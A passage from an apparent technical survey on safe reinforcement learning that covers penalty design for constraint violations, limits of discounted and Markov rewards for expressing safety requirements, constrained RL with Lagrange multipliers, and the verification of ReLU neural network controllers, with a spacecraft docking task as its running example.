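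Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*. In deterministic systems, including those that run in continuous time, there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal controllers both safe and the best among safe ones. Any larger penalty has the same effect, so in theory a designer can set the penalty higher than necessary. They also note that computing the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible, because it depends on the dynamics, the rewards and the discount factor.

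### Random plants and the Minmax penalty

When the plant is random, the required penalty also depends on probabilities. Miller and colleagues extend their formula by dividing the penalty by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. If the rarest single transition has a probability of 0.1, that path could have a probability as low as 0.1ⁿ, so for ten steps the division would multiply the penalty by up to ten billion. The formula divides by a probability for the same reason as the 2/p in the example of the two routes, but uses a pessimistic bound in place of p.

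Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as safe if some later policy keeps the risk of a violation below p, and every unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The derivation of their penalty requires qγᴴ to exceed p. But they say that q cannot exceed p, so no penalty meets the condition. One action may have a risk just below p and another a risk just above it. Their expected penalties are then almost equal, so a modest difference in reward determines the choice. A usable result needs a gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions.

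Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build such a gap into their Minmax penalty. Their tasks are undiscounted, and every run ends in either a goal state or an unsafe state. Two properties of the task determine the penalty. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability δ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely, measured from the starting state where that difference is largest. (Pairs of policies with equal risk have to be left out, or δ would be zero in most tasks.) With ordinary rewards between RMIN and RMAX, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be below

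min{ RMIN, (RMIN − RMAX) × D/δ }

The second term comes from comparing the possible difference in reward with the difference in penalty. If RMIN is at most zero and RMAX at least zero, the rewards that two policies collect before the end can differ by at most (RMAX − RMIN) × D on average. If one policy is riskier, its risk is at least δ higher at some starting state, so a penalty of K lowers its average return there by at least δK more than the other policy's. When δK exceeds (RMAX − RMIN) × D, extra reward cannot make up for the extra risk.

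In a small example from the paper, one action leads directly to an unsafe state and another leads to the goal in two steps, each with a reward of −1. If actions always work as intended, D is 2 and δ is 1, so the threshold is −2. If they fail with probability p, δ shrinks to 1 − 2p, and the required penalty grows without limit as p approaches one half, where the choice of action no longer affects the outcome.

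By the theorem, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering unsafe states is below the threshold, whatever the other rewards are. The theorem also states that every optimal policy is unsafe if that reward is above the threshold, again for all other rewards. This is too strong, because when the safe route also earns more, the optimal policy takes it without any penalty. The threshold is better understood as a worst case over possible rewards.

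"Safe" also has a weaker meaning here than in the previous section. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of a violation. If that probability is zero, the policy meets the probability-one standard. If every policy has at least a 5% risk, one with a 5% risk counts as safe. The theorem does not cover unsafe states that a run can pass through and leave, so it does not apply to a deputy that briefly exceeds its speed limit and then docks.

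Computing D and δ exactly requires knowledge of all policies, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty during training as the difference between the lowest and highest values the learner has predicted so far. This effectively sets δ to 1, which the theorem does not justify for a random plant. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the estimate still grows there, because each accidental violation lowers the predicted values.

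### From a safe optimum to a trained network

These results all concern the optimal policy, but training produces a network that is at best close to optimal. Suppose the penalty for a violation is K = 100 and violating the constraint can gain the controller at most 0.5 in other rewards. A network whose return is 0.5 below the optimum could be violating the constraint in up to 1% of runs, since 0.5 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.5, or it could be safe and a little slow, and the return alone does not distinguish the two cases.

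A larger K would lower that 1%, but it makes learning harder. Massiani and colleagues point out that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and badly conditioned numerical problems. If the penalty for a violation is two million and a better route gains 2, an error of one part in a million in the predicted penalty is as large as the benefit of the better route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the reward for stepping into lava in a small grid world from 0 to −5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed convergence. Thomas and colleagues found a similar trade-off on simulated robots, where a larger K led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward.

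Exploration causes a separate problem, because a learner without a model of the plant finds out about a penalty by incurring it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, note that such a learner must violate the constraints often enough for the negative effect to spread back to the earlier states that made a violation likely. A rare violation may hardly appear in the training data. If it occurs once in 100,000 steps, a training run of two million steps contains about 20 examples, spread over the states the policy happened to visit.

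Some algorithms also optimise something other than the return. Soft actor-critic, a popular one, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, to keep the controller exploring. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied what this does to penalties in deterministic plants. The optimal policy then chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

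exp(q(s, a)/α)

where q is the action's long-term value, including the bonus, and α, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty reproduces the constrained optimum exactly, although a large one comes as close as desired. Suppose the controller has one safe and one unsafe action at every step, with values 10 apart and a temperature of 1. It picks the unsafe action with a probability of about 0.005% each time, which adds up to a 1.8% chance over 400 steps.

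An engineer can remedy this by training with randomness and then always taking the most likely action in operation, because above a finite penalty the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained problem. The experiments in *Viability of Future Actions* suggest that the entropy bonus even helps with safety in this case. In a grid world with a cliff, policies trained at higher temperatures stayed further from the edge and were more robust to random disturbances to their actions, but took longer to reach the target. The bonus favours states with many safe actions, and states near the edge have fewer. This robustness is an empirical finding that the theorem does not cover.

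The practical algorithm of Thomas and colleagues is built on soft actor-critic, so their bound on K does not strictly apply to it. The bound also assumes a correct model of the plant, while their algorithm learns its model from data. They prove a version of the bound for imperfect models that output a set of possible next states, provided the set always contains the true one. In their experiments, however, they averaged over several learned models, because assuming the worst case seemed to hinder exploration.

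### How often penalty-trained controllers violate constraints

Dalal and colleagues made an early comparison between penalties and a "safety layer", an extra step that changes an unsafe action to the nearest one predicted to be safe. They used four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, in which touching the boundary ended the run. The penalty applied within a set distance of the boundary, and they trained ten controllers for each of six distances. With every setting, a significant share of runs ended in a violation, and the number of violations showed no clear trend with distance. Controllers with the safety layer had no violations in any of the ten repetitions on any task.

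In the ball tasks, the violations probably came from a failure of learning rather than from penalties that were too small. Rewards there were never negative and leaving the region ended the run, so leaving could only reduce the total reward, even without a penalty. Controllers trained without one still left the region. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty itself may have been part of the problem. It was 1,000 for each step near a wall, and a crash stopped further penalties. A ship that needed five steps to leave the penalised zone would lose about 5,000, while one that hit the wall on the next step would lose about 1,000 plus the 1,000 it could have received at the target. The incentive to crash disappears if the penalty continues afterwards, as in the construction of Thomas and colleagues.

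The comparison also favours the safety layer somewhat. Dalal and colleagues first fitted the layer's model to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Some of these episodes could end in violations, which the count of zero excludes. The training algorithm dates from 2015, and they varied the width of the penalised zone but not the size of the penalty. The result is good evidence that an untuned penalty can fail badly, but little evidence of how well a penalty can work at its best.

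Penalties do better against algorithms that limit the expected cost. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on simulated robots in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard algorithm of this kind. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made one of these tasks harder by ending the run at any collision. They compared their learned penalty with CPO and with an algorithm that adjusts the weight of the cost during training. They set the allowed cost to zero and averaged each method's results over ten training runs. The failure rate stayed relatively high with both of the other algorithms. It was far lower with the learned penalty, though not zero, and returns were lower too.

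Miller and colleagues report the best results for a penalty based on a formula. At each step, their networks choose between an experimental controller and a trusted backup, rather than steering a vehicle directly, in tasks such as following another car or aircraft. None of the networks caused a collision in the reported tests, including tests from starting conditions absent from training. But they evaluated each network after every round of training and kept the best version among those that were safe in those evaluations, so the selection contributed to the result. In one task, training produced a safe policy only when the layers had 1,024 units instead of 512. The theorem guarantees a safe optimum regardless of the network, but it does not guarantee that a network of a given size can represent that optimum or that training will find it.

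For the docking task, the fullest figures come from the simulations by Mandal and colleagues mentioned in the previous section. They trained seven networks with PPO as in the original benchmark, whose reward includes a penalty for speeding, and ran each from 4,000 random starting points:

| Hidden layers | Obeyed speed limit | Docked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 units | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
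| 2 × 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 2 × 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 2 × 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 2 × 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 4 × 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 2 × 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Mandal and colleagues conclude that docking is fairly easy to learn even for small networks, while safety is harder and does not appear robust even in large ones. The largest network broke the speed limit in about 320 of its 4,000 simulations (8%), but a much smaller one had no recorded violations, so size alone does not explain the differences. The table appears to contain one trained network per design, so chance differences between training runs may account for much of the variation. The simulations test a given network from different starting points, so they do not measure how reliably the training method produces a safe one.

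Speeding did not lead to faster docking. The network with two layers of 32 units broke the limit in 95% of its runs and took 59 steps on average, while the one with two layers of 64 units stayed within it and took 55. A controller can therefore be both safe and quick from these starting points, but the training procedure produced such a controller in only one case. The penalty may have been too small in the other cases, or training may have stopped short of the optimum, and the figures are not enough to tell which.

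Even the 64-unit network has only passed a test. If 100% means no violation in 4,000 runs, the calculation from the first section puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of unsafe runs at about 0.075%. The runs started at rest, within 10 m of the chief on each axis, so that limit does not apply to an approach from 100 m at nearly the maximum permitted speed.

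## Constraints that no fixed reward function expresses

The penalties in the previous section depend on facts about the plant, such as its number of states or the smallest risk in it. A designer often has to write the reward before knowing these facts or the transition probabilities. With discounted returns, no single reward function works for the constraint "always safe" under all possible transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on past violations.

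### Two policies and a discount factor

Suppose a controller can follow one of two policies. Policy A violates the constraint immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays safe forever. Policy B starts safely but has a 0.0001 chance of a violation at every later step, so it eventually violates the constraint with probability one. The probability of "always safe" is 0.95 under A and 0 under B.

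Let the reward be 1 for each step before a violation and 0 from then on. The expected returns are 0.95/(1 − γ) for A and 1/(1 − 0.9999γ) for B:

| Discount factor γ | Return of A | Return of B | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95 | 99.0 | B |
| 0.999 | 950 | 909 | A |
| 0.99999 | 95,000 | 9,091 | A |

A has the higher return once γ exceeds about 0.9981. That threshold depends on B's risk per step. If the risk were one in 100 million, the threshold would be 0.99999981, and B would have the higher return even at the discount factor in the last row.

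A larger penalty only widens B's lead. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of K at the moment of violation lowers A's return by 0.05K but B's by only about 0.0098K, because most of B's violations happen thousands of steps later.

### Why no discounted reward works for every plant

Alur and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. They studied translations, which turn a formula into a reward and a discount factor below 1. A translation can use the states, actions, starting state and the propositions that hold in each state, but not the transition probabilities. The reward may depend on the whole history of the run. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities, every policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. They showed that no translation preserves optimality for "always safe" or for "eventually reach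 the goal".

Policies A and B are enough to show why no translation preserves optimality for safety. Suppose one did, and let q be B's risk per step. If q is 0, B is safer than A, so B must have the higher return, by some amount ε. If q is positive, however small, B is certain to violate the constraint eventually, so A must have the higher return. But a tiny q hardly changes B's return, because discounting makes everything after some step t worth less than a quarter of ε, and a small enough q makes a violation before step t arbitrarily unlikely. B therefore still has the higher return, which is a contradiction. The argument places no limit on the reward's memory, so more memory would not help.

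Alur and colleagues write out the proof for "eventually reach the goal" and note that it adapts easily to safety. In their proof, the discounted reward favours a quick route that sometimes fails over a slow route that always succeeds.

The theorem still allows a good reward for a particular plant. Alur and colleagues describe constructions from other researchers that work for any LTL formula in any finite plant if the discount factor is high enough. The required value depends on the transition probabilities, so no single discount factor is high enough for every plant. In the docking task, the designer knows the equations of motion, so the theorem does not prevent them from finding a suitable reward. The theorem matters when someone wants to train a controller on a system that nobody has modelled.

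### Average rewards and reward machines

Since discounting causes the problem, one remedy is to score a policy by its long-run average reward per step. This works for "always safe" if the reward has memory, which a reward machine provides. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads a trace and outputs a reward at each step. For the speed rule, it needs only the two states from the automaton for G *slow*. It outputs 1 at every step in "no violation yet" and 0 at every step in "violation", which it never leaves.

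A trace that stays safe forever then has an average of 1, and any other trace has an average of 0. For all transition probabilities, the expected average therefore equals the probability of staying safe, which here is 0.95 for A and 0 for B. Alur and colleagues prove the same for "eventually reach", with the rewards 0 and 1 swapped. The machine needs its memory because a reward that checks only the current step would average 0.9975 for a deputy that exceeds its speed limit on one step in every 400, while the machine's average is 0.

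A weakness of long-run averages is that no finite stretch of time affects them, so a deputy that waits a thousand years before docking has the same average as one that docks at once.

Some formulas defeat even this method. Take G F *docked*, which requires the deputy to be docked again and again forever, and a machine that outputs 1 on every step on which the deputy is docked. Compare two policies:

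- The deputy docks for one step in every 1,000, forever. It satisfies the formula with certainty, and its average reward is 0.001.
- The deputy stays docked forever with probability 0.9 and drifts away for good with probability 0.1. It satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, and its average reward is 0.9.

The machine gives a higher average reward to the policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. A machine with more states could continue to output 1 for 1,000 steps after each docking, but it would fail in the same way if the deputy docked only once in a million steps. Alur and colleagues prove that no finite machine that reads only propositions such as *docked* can avoid this failure in all plants. A finite machine has only finitely many loops, so there is a smallest gap between its average reward when the deputy is always docked and when it never is. As dockings become rarer,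 the average reward approaches its value for a deputy that never docks.

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine could succeed if it were designed for one particular set of states and actions, still without knowledge of the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) showed that such a machine exists for every LTL formula. The machine records each transition that occurs. Once the record contains a loop that satisfies the formula, the machine assigns one action to each state in the loop and gives a reward of 1 for as long as the controller takes those actions. If the controller deviates, the reward drops to 0 until a transition occurs that is not yet in the record.

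The machine must require particular actions because a bad loop can stay within the states of a good one. Suppose the task is to visit state s₁ infinitely often, and the controller can move between s₀ and s₁ or stay in s₀. Rewarding every step spent in these two states would give the maximum reward to a controller that never left s₀. The machine avoids the problem with rare dockings because it detects the loop itself, even if a docking occurs on only one step in a million.

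This machine can be very large. A product of plant and automaton with 10 states and 2 actions has up to 200 transitions, and the record could be any of about 10⁶⁰ subsets of them. The result also assumes finitely many states, all of which the controller can observe, so it does not apply directly to the docking task, where positions and velocities are continuous.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also shows that the memory is necessary, even when the designer knows every probability. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never leaves home. A machine that tracks whether the number of visits is "none", "one" or "more than one", and outputs 1 only in the state "one", distinguishes the two cases.

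### Limits on learning from samples

Even with a correct reward, an algorithm still has to learn a good policy from it. One standard for learning algorithms is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ, the task and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues proved that none exists for safety specifications.

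Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, illustrate the difficulty with a pair of plants. Both start in a state with two actions. One action leads to a goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The plants differ only in which action does which. A learner that has not yet seen anything happen can only guess, and in at least one of the plants it will guess wrong at least half the time. The chance of seeing nothing in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so a failure probability of at most δ requires

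N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

For δ = 5%, this is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The second figure is more than the two million steps Kresse and colleagues used to train each docking controller. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every plant. The same argument applies whether the task is "eventually reach the goal" or "never reach the dead end".

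Yang and colleagues then show that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trace satisfies it. They call these formulas finitary. "Within the speed limit for the next 400 steps" and "docked within 2,000 steps" are finitary, but "always within the speed limit" and "eventually docked" are not.

They also tested existing algorithms on one of their plants, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. A user who does not know p cannot tell when training has run long enough.

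These results limit logical specifications themselves, so giving the learner a formula instead of a reward would not help. Policy B stays safe forever with probability 1 if its risk per step is exactly 0, and with probability 0 if the risk is one in a billion. Hardly any experiment could distinguish the two plants, yet the right answers for them are opposite. With γ = 0.99, the same change lowers B's discounted return only from 100 to 99.99999. Because small errors in the estimated probabilities have small effects on the discounted return, algorithms can learn discounted rewards from a bounded number of samples, but such rewards cannot express the requirement to stay safe forever.

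Alur and colleagues show that altering the plant used for training, for instance by adding states or ending some runs at random, does not solve this problem in general. They consider modified plants that take at most one step in the original plant for each step of their own. No such modification, combined with a discounted reward, can guarantee that policies close to optimal in training are close to optimal for "always safe".

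*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm with a weaker guarantee. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k in round k and increasingly strict accuracy requirements. With probability one, all its policies are optimal from some round onwards. This answers another question that Alur and colleagues had left open, whether any algorithm could learn LTL objectives even in the limit. But observing the algorithm doesn't reveal when it has reached that round. In the example of policies A and B, the discount factor first favours A in round 528. If B's risk were one in 100 million per step, the discount factor would not favour A until after round five million.

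### Finite missions, extra knowledge and discounted logics

Real missions end, and over a finite mission policy B may be the better choice. In the first 400 steps B has a 3.9% chance of a violation, against 5% for A. B remains safer for missions of up to 512 later steps, and A is safer for longer ones. The discounted return with γ = 0.99 gives most of its weight to the first few hundred steps, so it ranks the policies correctly for the shorter missions but wrongly for the longer ones, including a mission that lasts forever.

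A fixed horizon also makes learning feasible, because events with a probability per step far below 1/H hardly matter in a run of H steps. Yang and colleagues prove the positive half of their result by turning a finitary formula into an ordinary reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms exist. The number of samples still grows with the length of the mission. The controller in an earlier section acts 10 times a second for 1,000 hours, so it needs a risk per step below 3 in 10 billion to keep its total risk at 1%. Confirming this by observation alone, at 95% confidence, would take more than 30 years of operation without a violation.

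Another way to get a guarantee is to supply some knowledge of the plant. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a quantity called the recurrence time. Under a fixed memoryless policy, any run in a finite plant eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a set twice. By then, the run so far probably shows which states it will keep visiting forever.

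Given an upper limit T on this time for all policies without memory, the number of samples their algorithm needs grows only polynomially with T, the size of the plant, 1/ε and 1/δ. The algorithm treats every action it has not yet tried often enough as certain to succeed, which encourages the controller to try it. The algorithm stops once the current policy can reach only well-tested actions within T steps.

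The user has to get T from somewhere. Perez and colleagues show how to calculate a limit from the smallest nonzero transition probability, pmin, and the number of states, n:

T ≤ 2n · log(ε/2)/log(1 − pminⁿ)

With pmin = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this gives about 295,000 steps for a plant with four states and more than 700 billion for one with ten. These are worst cases, and an engineer who understands the system may be able to justify a much smaller T. Other reviewed algorithms instead require the user to know which transitions are possible. Each guarantee is only as reliable as the user's knowledge. If the true pmin is smaller than the user assumed, the algorithm may stop before an important transition has occurred.

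Some researchers change the logic instead, so that later events count for less. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show that learning is possible if, for any tolerance, there is a horizon beyond which the rest of the trace can change its score by no more than that tolerance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, everything after step 459 contributes less than 1% of the highest possible return. They show that discounted reward machines meet this condition, as do two LTL-like objectives from other researchers. But discounting changes what the constraint means. A discounted "always" can give a score of 99 out of 100 to policy B, which is certain to violate the original constraint.

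The weakest option is a best-effort guarantee. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that runs for as long as the user allows, then returns a policy and a bound on how far that policy is from the best one. In bad cases the bound is 1, so the policy could be as poor as possible.

### Violation budgets and weighted sums

So far the aim has been to satisfy a formula with the highest possible probability. Expected-cost constraints instead set a budget for violations. They raise a different problem, even when the designer knows the plant completely.

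Suppose the robot from the previous section has a short route worth 10 and a safe route worth 8. The short route has a 10% chance of a violation, and the budget is an average of 0.05 violations per run. The best policy within the budget is to choose each route at random half the time, which is worth 9. No penalty K singles out this policy. If K is below 20, the robot should always take the short route, and if K is above 20, it should always take the safe one. If K is exactly 20, both routes are worth 8 after the penalty, and so is every mixture of them, including mixtures that exceed the budget.

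If the budget is zero, only the safe route is allowed, and any K above 20 selects it. In this example, a weighted sum of reward and cost can enforce a strict ban on violations and fails only when the designer tolerates some.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) study the same difficulty in tasks that run forever in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible at the base. Choosing uniformly at random among the available actions solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

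To turn this into a single reward, let each step at the base be worth 1 and each step in the regions be worth λ₁ and λ₂. The best policy then depends on the weights:

| Weights | Best policy | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base as often as possible, which is half the time | The regions share the other half but need two thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in region 1 forever | The agent never visits region 2 |
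| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in region 2 forever | The agent never visits region 1 |
| Both equal to 1 | Any policy | The reward does not favour the right one |

The correct policy is optimal when both weights are 1, but so is every other policy, and an algorithm that maximises the reward will not necessarily find the correct one.

An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy without memory or randomness. In this task, such a policy would always leave the base for the same region and never visit the other, so the agent needs randomness or memory. With memory, it could repeat a fixed cycle: one step at the base, two in region 1, one at the base, two in region 2. A designer who wants predictable behaviour may well prefer this cycle to random choices.

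Many algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning adjust the weights during training. The weights are called Lagrange multipliers, and the usual rule is

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η × (observed average of reward i − required average cᵢ))

where η is a step size. If the agent spends too little time in region 1, λ₁ rises and makes that region more attractive. There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. With the best multipliers, the highest value of the weighted problem is exactly the best value that the constraints allow. In the monitoring task, that happens at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Knowing the multipliers still doesn't give the agent a policy, as the last row of the table shows.

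In practice the multipliers rise and fall around 1, and the policy switches between extremes. The agent stays in region 1 until λ₁ has dropped, returns to the base, and later moves to region 2. Averaged over a long time, its behavior satisfies the constraints, but if an engineer stops training and keeps the latest policy, that policy violates them.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adding the multipliers to the state. They train a policy π(s, λ) that selects actions for any values of the multipliers λ, and they keep updating λ while the controller operates, so that the multipliers record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the main reward is within a small amount, proportional to η, of the best possible.

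They tested this on a larger task with four regions, in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. In the small monitoring task, they also ran a standard method that keeps learning while it adjusts the multipliers. Its averages also met the requirements, but its policy took about 8,000 rounds of ten steps to react after a multiplier passed 1. With state augmentation, the policy switched immediately because it had already learned what to do for the new weights.

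The guarantee applies only to long-run averages, so the agent can fall short at one time and make up for it later. That is acceptable for monitoring but not for collisions. The proof also assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. A hard constraint allows zero violations, and no policy can have fewer than that, so the theorem does not cover hard constraints.

### Which preferences a Markov reward can express

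A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). It can express a task in the sense of making a given policy optimal, provided the policy uses no memory or randomness. For example, it can give 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. But this requires the designer to know the desired policy in advance.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore use a stricter definition, under which a reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The same gap between the optimum and the trained network limited the penalty theorems in the previous section.

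Under this definition, a task with several rewards reduces to a single Markov reward only if the designer ranks policies by a weighted sum of those rewards. "Maximise performance, provided that safety is above a threshold" does not reduce this way, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or none can. Suppose the designer accepts a collision risk of up to 1%. A policy with a risk of 1.1% must rank below one with a risk of 0.9%, however well it performs, but differences in risk below 1% should not affect the ranking. A weighted sum subtracts the same amount for each extra 0.1% of risk, whether the total is above or below 1%. A single Markov reward also cannot express a preference that puts safety first and uses performance only to break ties, unless the two rewards agree completely, conflict completely or one of them is the same for all policies.

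Skalse and Abate also show that designers cannot make a controller cautious by transforming its reward. Many people would prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe this preference with a utility that grows more slowly as the return gets larger. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces such a utility over all possible traces, because a new Markov reward that keeps the traces in the same order can change the return only by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

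In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. They found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward captures. One example has two states with two actions each, and three of the four possible policies are acceptable.

One example is a guard who passes two doors and must check at least one. The guard can check both doors, only the first, or only the second. If these three acceptable policies have the same return, skipping either door must earn as much as checking it, so skipping both, the one unacceptable policy, has that return too. Allowing the acceptable policies to have different returns solves the problem, since a reward of 1 for each check gives a return of 2 for checking both doors, 1 for checking only one, and 0 for skipping both.

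For some tasks this relaxation is not enough. Suppose the guard has to check both doors or neither. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because each pair contains one check and one skip at each door. So the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. A reward machine that records what the guard did at the first door solves this. Abel and colleagues provide polynomial-time algorithms that decide whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a given task and finite environment, and construct one if it does.

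Memory does not help a reward express requirements about what a controller could do, as opposed to what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". For a single known plant, the designer can list the states from which a return is possible and penalise all others. But apart from trivial cases, no single reward expresses such a requirement in every plant. A ban on entering irrecoverable states has the same problem, because which states are irrecoverable depends on the plant. Using LTL does not remove the difficulty, because LTL formulas describe only what happens along a trace.

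## Checking a neural network on its own

Whatever reward an engineer chooses, training ends with a fixed network, a function f that turns an observed state into an action. Input-output verification asks about this function alone, without the plant. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of the query: for every input x,

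P(x) → Q(f(x))

The precondition P describes a region of inputs, and the postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs. Both are usually sets of linear inequalities. A verification tool tries either to find a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q, or to prove that none exists.

For the docking task, take a deputy about 100 m ahead of the chief, closing at slightly less than the speed limit. The precondition could be

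−5 ≤ x ≤ 5, 95 ≤ y ≤ 105, −0.01 ≤ vx ≤ 0.01, −0.39 ≤ vy ≤ −0.38

and the postcondition Fy ≥ 0, which forbids any thrust towards the chief.

### ReLU units and the number of cases

Most verification tools are built for networks of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive z passes through unchanged, and a negative z becomes zero. If the sign of z is known at every unit, the network reduces to a linear function, and a linear program (a standard, fast kind of optimisation) can check the postcondition.

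However, the signs depend on the input. Over a small region of inputs, many units keep the same sign and add no cases, but each unit whose sign is undetermined doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and 50 give about 10¹⁵.

Not all of these cases can occur. Each unit in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary. A docking controller has only four inputs, and 256 such boundaries cut a four-dimensional space into at most about 178 million pieces, far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) combinations of signs. A second layer of 256 units can cut each piece again, which raises the limit to about 3 × 10¹⁶. Because the controller has so few inputs, it should be easier to check than an image classifier with the same number of units.

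No known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof. A method that was fast on all networks could therefore be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, such as 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of three-part clauses such as "a or not b or c".

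A ReLU network can encode any such list, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes the unit ReLU(b − a − c). This unit outputs 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To exclude inputs such as 0.5, a second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, where each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Any input that makes the first output 1 and the second 0 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

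*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 test networks of this type, which had up to 100 variables each. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it gives little indication of how long a particular network will take to check.

### From satisfiability solving to branch and bound

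Early tools treated the query as a satisfiability problem. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, describe tools based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical choices with arithmetic. The solver receives the network's equations, the precondition and the negation of the postcondition. It assumes a sign for one unit, checks whether the linear constraints still have a solution, and moves on to the next unit. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and tries the other sign. If every path ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. Other tools use mixed-integer programming and give each unit a variable that equals 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. Both approaches can take a lot of time and memory.

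Bounds are cheaper. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, with the postcondition y ≤ 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x, so the property is true. Interval arithmetic looks at each unit separately. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each unit's output lies in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This does not prove that y ≤ 1.5. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but intervals do not record that the two units share an input.

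Splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of x solves this and proves the property. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. If x is at most 0, the same holds with the units swapped.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared input instead. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

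for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When they are added, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property without a split.

Linear bounds are not always this tight. Take

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

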